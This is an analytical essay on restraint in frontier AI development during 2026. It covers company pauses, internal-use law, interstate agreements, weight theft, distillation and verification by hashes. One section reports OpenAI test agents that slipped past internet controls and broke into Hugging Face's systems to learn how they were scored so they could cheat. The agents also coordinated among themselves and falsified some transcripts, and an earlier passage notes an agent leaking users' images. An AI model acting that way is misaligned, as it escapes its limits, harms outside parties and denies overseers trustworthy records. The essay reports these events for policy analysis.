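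The classifiers in the second row are programs that detect harmful requests. Amodei wrote that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay was instead meant mainly to improve the security of the next model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

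If Anthropic pauses a release, it can still use the finished model internally for research. Delaying pretraining postpones the next model for everyone, including Anthropic's own staff. The limits on internal deployment fall between the two. Rivals judging Anthropic's restraint might find these limits the most informative, because they show that the company will sometimes forgo using a model it already has.

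Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead if competitors kept working at the same speed and Anthropic made no other progress in the meantime. The second condition is doubtful, because researchers can improve their methods and data while they wait and then start from a better position in January.

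Anthropic did move some of those researchers to safety and security work. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams had already transferred, and that more than 100 others were following. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Moving people away from capabilities work means Anthropic gives up more by delaying, which makes the delay more convincing. But Anthropic calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and it can move the staff back.

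### OpenAI's pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI had already slowed down after problems with unreleased models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments and monitor more of its models' written reasoning.

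The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent found a gap in the limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot service, leaking users' images.

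The new requirements that OpenAI described to Mills concern the pace of releases. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a measure that could restrict development itself. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model that gave each one 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5 and a loss of about 1.61, compared with 2.08 for the first model.

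As Kaplan summarises the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The limits would depend on safety progress rather than on what rivals deploy. They would also apply to models the company never meant to sell, which a rule about releases would not cover.

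Pachocki accepts that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. According to 凤凰网, he also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't fully measure the gains from letting a model reason at length. The figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

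In their post, Altman and Brockman go further and call for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They don't explain how anyone would enforce the limits. Reece notes that Amodei is more concerned about the speed of progress, and OpenAI's leaders about how far it should go. Amodei's waiting period would delay the use of a reserve model in research, while a ceiling on intelligence could stop the company from building the model at all.

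### Which laws reach internal use

California's SB 53 applies directly to internal use, mainly by requiring companies to assess and report risks. Besides the regular summaries they send to the state, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must report certain incidents even if no customer had access to the model, such as when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

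The law does not set a waiting period or require the state's permission before internal use begins. It also exempts the summaries of internal risk from California's public records law, so a rival can't read them to check whether a company is keeping its promise, although state officials can.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on a developer placing the model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a withheld model that helps to build a commercial one is essential to it. A company that used the withheld model only for research would have a good case that most of the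 Act doesn't apply.

Other laws also affect internal use. The export control order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the US government has already restricted who may use a model inside a company. But the restriction was based on nationality, and American staff could still use the model for any research they liked. Ordinary liability law can apply when internal use harms outsiders. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says he wants to preserve this kind of liability alongside new regulation. But such lawsuits usually come after the damage, and they don't protect competitors from a company that uses its model safely and gets further ahead.

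AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. Its first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and government testers or licensed outside ones could block internal training as well as releases. He is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but says he is more enthusiastic about stopping the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards, because that would reward companies for making their models safer.

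## Proposals for restraint between states

A government that made its own AI companies slow down would still have to worry about foreign ones, and no court could enforce a deal between countries. Proposals for restraint between states rely instead on agreements backed by inspections, on promises that would hurt the state that broke them, or on threats.

### When a rival is about to deploy

The "rival AI deployment problem" is how a government should respond when it has strong evidence that a rival state will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears for its own interests if that happens. In the standard form of the problem, one very capable system arrives suddenly, states control the technology, and each state knows how far along the other is. These assumptions fit 2026 poorly. Companies lead the field, and intelligence agencies have badly misjudged rivals before,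 as when the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had in the late 1950s.

The government could accept the rival's deployment. That would avoid a conflict, but the rival would then decide alone how safe the system has to be and how to use it. Great powers have occasionally accepted changes this large. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its nuclear monopoly, and Britain gave way to American dominance without a war. But the political scientist Graham Allison examined sixteen cases in which a rising power challenged an established one and found that twelve ended in war.

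It could also threaten to stop the rival. Threats might begin with sanctions, such as cutting off access to American cloud computing, and go on to covert sabotage or air strikes. Sabotage often only delays a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges but did not end its programme. A government whose first threat fails may feel it has to make a more dangerous one.

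The main argument for an agreement before deployment is that the other two responses are worse. Under its two main clauses, neither state would deploy a system until it could prove that the system pursues the goals its makers intend, and the two would agree in advance on what it may be used for. Both could easily accept medical research and clean energy but would find it hard to accept the promotion of one government's ideology. Many uses fall in between, such as research in fundamental physics, which could lead to new energy sources or new weapons.

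A state could announce a one-sided reserve at any time without anyone's consent. But such a reserve restricts only the timing of deployment. Once a rival has deployed, the holder can use its own system however it likes, safely or not. The agreement would also cover safety and purpose. The standard form of the problem also counts starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI as deployment. Under that definition, a state would need its rival's agreement before it could build a reserve at all.

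It is less clear why the leading state would sign an agreement. Fear of attack is one plausible reason, but then the negotiations would depend on the same threats they are meant to replace. The leading state would also have to convince the other side that it would keep its word after deployment, when it might be far stronger.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, is about the leader's side of this problem. It defines "trampling" an adversary as threatening that country's survival. The United States would be acting in its own interest by promising not to do this, since a frightened adversary might start a war to stop American AI development.

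A simplified version of the paper's model shows how much reassurance is needed. Suppose that being trampled would do the adversary 100 units of harm, and that a war would do it 20 but end the danger of being trampled. The adversary attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. If it sees a 50% chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage, and a 60% chance that the United States would abuse that advantage, the chance of being trampled is 30% and it attacks. If American promises cut the 60% to 30%, the chance of being trampled falls to 15% and the adversary does not attack, even though it still distrusts the United States.

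Words alone may not achieve that, so Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if the state breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever the state does later | Paying researchers to make models follow such a vow | An aggressive state would pay it too |
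| Instalment cost | Later, whatever the state does | Continuing to fund that research | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if the state keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Suppose dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive government. Spending 10 now to look peaceful doesn't change its later incentive, because the money is gone either way and breaking its promise still gains it 50. A penalty of 10 for breaking the promise would still leave it 40 ahead, so only a penalty of at least 50 stops it. This is the earlier compliance condition when detection is certain.

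In the basic model, a promise with a large enough penalty works by removing an aggressive government's reason to attack. It doesn't reveal whether a government is aggressive, because aggressive and non-aggressive governments would both make it. Sunk and instalment costs can't remove the reason to attack, which is why Patell and Guest rate them poorly.

Powerful AI makes every kind of signal harder to believe. A country made enormously rich by AI might easily absorb a penalty that looks ruinous today. Governments also change, and the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is possible. A sincere promise made in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what the country would do with a decisive advantage.

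The alternative is to make trampling impossible, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or always refuses to use them against other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Adversaries would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret model without the restriction. A model that obeyed the restriction could still help invent an ordinary weapon or train an unrestricted successor. Developers could try to make the restriction pass from each model to the next, but the same technique could also pass on bad goals and prevent anyone from correcting them.

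### Steps the United States could take

*Demonstrating Restraint* sketches a package of measures that the US government could begin now. None would be enough alone, but several together might be.

Diplomacy could show where states' interests overlap and help Washington learn when its assurances weren't working. But a government gives nothing up by making private assurances, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, but foreign governments might not know those records or trust the officials to remain restrained.

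The government could also have developers write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. Rules on government use could require public notice before anyone changed those passages, and audits if anyone removed them. Hardware that prevents chips from running certain kinds of AI would be a stronger safeguard, but might take several years to develop.

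The Defense Department protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, some of which are disclosed to only a handful of members of Congress. It could end this limited disclosure for weapons developed with AI, and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. That declaration would be close to a reserve posture between states, and would resemble Roosevelt's wartime promise about poison gas.

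Congress could demand a say before any first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent retaliation. The wording would matter because an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over in an hour. Such an attack would not meet the definition of a significant armed conflict in a 2014 bill on consulting Congress, which required a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president withhold information from most members indefinitely.

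Patell and Guest describe three stronger mechanisms, which they consider very unlikely to win American consent today:

- **Escrow.** The United States would place something valuable under a third party's control and lose it if it broke the promise. Computer chips are a good candidate, because Americans could keep using them remotely while another country held them and could destroy them. If the United States got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could simply wait and attack afterwards. It might also seize the deposit by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its adversary.
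- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had removed the lock. Either side might try to fool the sensors. A simpler lock that disables a missile over a particular country would be harder to deceive, because it only has to know where it is.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would shut down important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 Iran deal had a partial precedent in its "snapback", which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States could build replacements that lacked the switch.

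The stronger mechanisms face the same problem that companies have with contracts and escrow, but it is much larger for states, because a court can at least collect a penalty from a company.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects states to restrain each other through threats. It argues that a state making a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking its training runs and, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. Rivals would have reason to act whether or not the project went well, because the state could use a superintelligence to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since each state knows its rivals would respond this way, none should make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear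 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote later in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest quote this line and object that it overlooks the possibility that states might earn each other's trust. They also note that analysts differ widely on how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

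Sabotage is a weaker basis for stability than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked, but a state that relies on sabotage has to strike before its rival's AI project succeeds. It therefore needs to know how far the project has progressed and to decide, on incomplete intelligence, which training run would be too dangerous to allow. An attack on a data centre might also kill people and start the war it was supposed to prevent.

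The threat of sabotage also requires some reassurance, because a state will stop its project only if it believes that stopping will spare it from attack. Measures like those in *Demonstrating Restraint* could therefore be useful even to a government that relies mainly on sabotage.

### Would disclosing a reserve invite an attack?

Even mild signals of restraint can frighten a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to expect such weapons. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since a rule change is weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Announcing a finished capability is much stronger evidence of one.

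In the earlier example, American promises lowered the adversary's estimate of its chance of being trampled to 15%. Now suppose the United States announces a reserve, and the adversary raises its estimate of a decisive American advantage from 50% to 90%. If it still sees a 30% chance that the United States would abuse that advantage, its estimate of being trampled rises to 27%, and it attacks. To prevent the attack, the United States would have to accompany the announcement with enough reassurance to cut the 30% to about 22%.

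But an attack accomplishes less once the model is finished. Bombs can destroy the chips that run it while copies of the weights survive elsewhere. If an attack would only halve the danger, it would be worth 13.5 to the adversary in this example, less than its cost of 20. The most dangerous time to disclose is probably late in development, when the project looks alarming and sabotage could still stop it. Iran was in a similar position before the 2025 attacks.

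This gives a state a reason to say nothing until it has finished the model and hidden copies of it. If rivals expect that, they have more reason to spy on its projects and to strike any they discover early. Most reserves would not carry the risk of a strike, because few capabilities would look decisive enough to justify a war. Rivals are more likely to try to steal a model that is a few months ahead at hacking than to bomb it.

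### Agreements not to build

Some proposals would prohibit states from having the capability at all. Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If the technology would be decisive, rivals have reason to attack before anyone gets it, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. A promise to hold the finished system in reserve would remove neither danger.

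The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to check compliance. People with this view think a promise not to deploy comes too late, because a sufficiently capable system could deceive its developers or escape during testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, which makes this concern harder to dismiss.

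A ban on building superintelligence would be easier to define than a promise about deployment, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention replaced arguments about use with a rule against possession. But methods keep improving, so a limit on the size of training runs would have to fall over time to have the same effect. A state would also gain more by cheating on a ban, because if it secretly built superintelligence, it would be the only one to have it.

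### Where the United States and China stand

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI and warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to hold any capability back.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, an AI governance centre at Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". Before Xi Jinping's return visit in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

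On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, often compared to the nuclear hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American and Chinese texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported.

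Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent in November and called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and for careful handling of differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

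A government could use the new channel to announce a reserve, or to ask whether a rival had really deployed something. But the channel's stated purpose is to report incidents, and a week before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent was still saying that the two sides had agreed to establish it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

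The main AI result from Shenzhen concerned military use. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Geneva Protocol, the new agreement restricts how states use a capability but leaves them free to build it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

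Trump used the same summit to oppose global regulation of superintelligence, as *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026) reported. That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent abroad. Bessent told an interviewer that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will hold back only while it leads. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and are expected to deal with tariffs.

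## How a withheld capability reaches others

When a company or state holds a capability in reserve, its restraint protects people from that capability only until a rival steals, copies or rebuilds it. AI adds another risk, because a model can act on computers outside its developer's control while the developer still thinks it is contained.

### Theft of the weights

The research institute RAND (2024) points out that a thief who has a model's weights needs only a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. By 2024, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

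RAND's report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insider threats. At level 4, it can probably stop most standard operations by the institutions best at hacking, such as the intelligence services of major powers, and at level 5 it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

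*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay about internal models, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3. That is too low for a withheld capability that frightens other governments, because the most likely thief would then be a state. The essay notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one level 4 measure, which restricts computers to approved programs. It also lists recent lapses, including Anthropic's accidental publication of source code for one of its products and the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April. These lapses exposed code and model access rather than weights, but they don't suggest that the company is ready to defend against a determined intelligence service.

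Anthropic's published security standard has covered criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* doubts that the company met even this standard. The corporate spies it covers include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 policy does more about insiders and recommends level 4 for the whole industry.

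Withholding a model could make it easier to protect. RAND notes that a commercial model usually has to stay online, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A developer could keep a withheld model on a few isolated machines, but giving hundreds of researchers daily access would remove most of that advantage. Thefts of internal models also tend to be more dangerous, because some of these models have no safeguards.

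### Distillation from any accessible version

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so anyone with an account can try it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 per account, which could pass for ordinary use. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability.

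MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In July, White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). Moonshot released K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 went on sale, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. If the accusation is true, Moonshot probably used Fable's answers to improve a model it had already largely built.

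On 8 September, American security agencies said the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations in July, saying that they lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). In September it defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

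The best evidence comes from a Reuters article, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026), rather than from either government. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese models. The article also notes that this practice, called distillation, is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

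How much distillation helps is less certain. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on it, but the company also wants tighter limits on their access to chips. Chan told a US congressional committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made innovations of their own. Distillation probably helps a follower stay close behind the leader more than it helps the follower overtake.

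A developer can almost entirely prevent rivals from training on its model's outputs by giving outsiders no access to the model. Restricted access makes such training possible on a small scale. Rivals can also train on any of the model's work that the developer publishes, such as a long mathematical proof, but they would get far fewer examples this way than from an account.

### Staff who move or talk

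Knowledge of how to build a model can leave a company without anyone copying a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how companies could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these insights. The report lists 44 ways they can get out and calls them "far harder to contain" than model weights.

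Its main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that few people understand the whole method. Suppose 200 people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it during a year. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If only 20 people know it, the chance is about 82%.

RAND defines five security levels for insights as well. At the lower levels, companies mostly extend ordinary security practices. At the top two, they might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication, some of which could take years to prepare. These restrictions would also slow research, so protecting its current lead might make a company less likely to gain the next one.

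Changing jobs is harder to restrict. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing employees from taking confidential documents or using protected methods, but a researcher who remembers which approaches failed can avoid them at a new employer.

### What an announcement gives away

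Even if nothing else leaks, when a developer announces a capability, rivals learn that they can reach it. Suppose a research team thinks there is an even chance that a goal is achievable and that, if it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. After three failures, the team should put the chance that the goal is achievable at about 11% and the chance that a fourth attempt will succeed at under 6%, so it would be sensible to give up.

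If a competitor then announces that it has reached the goal, the team learns that its three failures were bad luck. The fourth attempt's chance of success goes back up to 50%, although the team has learned nothing about the competitor's method. The team may also find it easier to fund more attempts. The real effect is usually smaller, because the competitor may have better data or more computers, and repeated failures also suggest that the team's approach is wrong.

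An announcement can also show others where to look. A mathematician who hears that someone has proved a conjecture can stop searching for counterexamples. After the December warning about cryptography, outsiders settled on a likely target within a few days.

A developer withholding a capability can reveal less by publishing only a hash of its evidence, but rivals can't judge the capability from a hash. The more evidence the developer gives them, the more they learn about what to try.

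### Independent rediscovery

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI then released its own, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, and had been open since the late 1970s. If Anthropic had kept its proof secret, OpenAI could still have published one.

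The companies may have found their proofs further apart than they released them, because a company that already has a proof will hurry to publish when a competitor does. Their cryptographic discoveries were reportedly about a month apart. Near-simultaneous discoveries are not very surprising, since leading developers build similar models and try them on the same well-known problems. A capability that fewer developers are looking for might stay exclusive for longer. Anthropic's lead in hacking appears to have lasted several months.

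Open-weight models give more people access because anyone can download them and strip their safeguards. Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall capability index, and that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag appears to be longer for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the latest estimate, from October, as six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

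Open models tend to lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on private ones and four to six months on public ones. One likely reason is that some models have trained on the public questions or close copies of them. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that placed the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

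Epoch AI's four-month average lag compares released models, so it understates how long an open-weight model would take to match a withheld one. If the withheld model is three months ahead of any released model and the usual lag is four months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive after about seven months.

### Theft or catching up

If the chance of theft is *p* each month, and each month is independent of the others, a secret survives *n* months with probability

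(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a withheld capability has a 2% chance of reaching others each month, the probability that it has not reached them is 0.98¹² = 0.785 after 12 months and 0.98²⁴ = 0.616 after 24 months. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services has a good basis for estimating the real figure.

| Months | Chance that nobody has stolen it | Open-weight models by then |
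|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.922 | Match today's best closed models on Epoch AI's average |
| 7 | 0.868 | Match them in hacking on Epoch AI's October estimate |
| 10 | 0.817 | Match them on the longest estimate from private benchmarks |
| 12 | 0.785 | Probably ahead of them |
| 24 | 0.616 | Probably far ahead of them |

On these figures, competitors will probably catch up before a thief succeeds. At a monthly risk of 2%, the chance that theft has occurred passes 50% only after almost three years. For it to pass 50% within seven months, the monthly risk would have to be above 9%.

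The real risk would probably rise when the holder announced the capability, and again as hacking tools improved. It would also rise if more than one company held the same secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their cryptographic findings. With two holders, each facing an independent 2% monthly risk, the chance that it stays secret for a year falls from 0.785 to 0.616.

Theft could do more damage than an open-weight release. It can give the model to a government or criminal group that could never have built one, and the holder may not notice for months. A very large lead would also expose the holder to theft for longer.

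For most capabilities, a promise to withhold it until another developer releases an equivalent would probably last months rather than years. The release that ends the promise could be an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw if it turns out to be dangerous.

### A model that acts outside its confines

An AI agent can take many actions without further instructions, including ones its developer has tried to prevent, whereas a nuclear warhead in storage does nothing until someone moves or fires it.

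In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model it had never planned to release.

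Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. No person had told them to attack it, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

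OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not link its own agents to it until 20 July.

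The developer's records may not fully show what happened either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights after the incident, but it expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

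A withheld model that attacked a rival's systems without orders would be a particular problem for a reserve posture, because the rival might see the attack as deployment and deploy its own model in response. The holder could truthfully say that it hadn't ordered the attack, but the rival would have little reason to believe it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety and called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Wider access could help potential victims prepare, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting out.

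A holder could remove this risk by storing the weights offline and never running the model. But the holder needs to run the model to show rivals what it can do and to test whether it is safe, and OpenAI's agents escaped during that kind of test.

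## Checking that a model is not being used

A developer that runs its withheld model only for tests still has to convince rivals that it isn't using the model for anything else. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development, labs had no way to confirm that their rivals had stopped, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out. A few methods have appeared since, but most are better suited to checking a promise not to train a model than a promise not to use one.

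To show that it is keeping a model in reserve, a holder has to prove four separate claims.

| Claim | Ways to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do what the holder declared | Tests by outside evaluators | The holder may exaggerate |
| The evaluators tested the model that the holder is keeping back | Hashes, cryptographic proofs | A slightly altered copy has a different hash |
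| Staff use the model only for permitted tests | Embedded evaluators, audits, whistleblowers | A test can produce useful work |
| No other copy is running elsewhere | Accounting for computing power, checks built into chips, whistleblowers | One copy needs few chips |

### Testing the declared capability

Outside evaluators already test models before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites a European code of practice that describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025.

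Unlike a company selling a model, which has a reason to make it look harmless, a company holding one in reserve may want it to look powerful so that rivals take its threat to deploy seriously. Its staff could train the model on questions they expect evaluators to ask, or secretly help it answer. Evaluators would therefore need to bring problems the company has never seen and watch the model solve them.

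### Filing a hash

The proposal by annawang to delay internal deployment relies on hashes, short fingerprints of data like those Anthropic published for its undisclosed software flaws. The developer files a hash of the model's weights with an auditor, who later computes the hash of the model under examination. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical. The auditor doesn't need to keep a copy of the model, so there is no extra copy to steal.

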